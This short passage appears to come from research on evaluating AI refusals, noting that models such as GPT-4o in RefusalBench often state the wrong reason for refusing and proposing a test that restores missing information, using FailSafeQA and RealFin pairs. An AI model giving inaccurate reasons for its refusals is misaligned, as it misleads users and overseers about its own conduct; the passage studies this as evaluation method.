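Models often give the wrong reason for refusing, as GPT-4o did in RefusalBench. A tester can check the stated reason by restoring the missing information and asking again. FailSafeQA and RealFin already have the material for this test because they pair each unanswerable question with its original.
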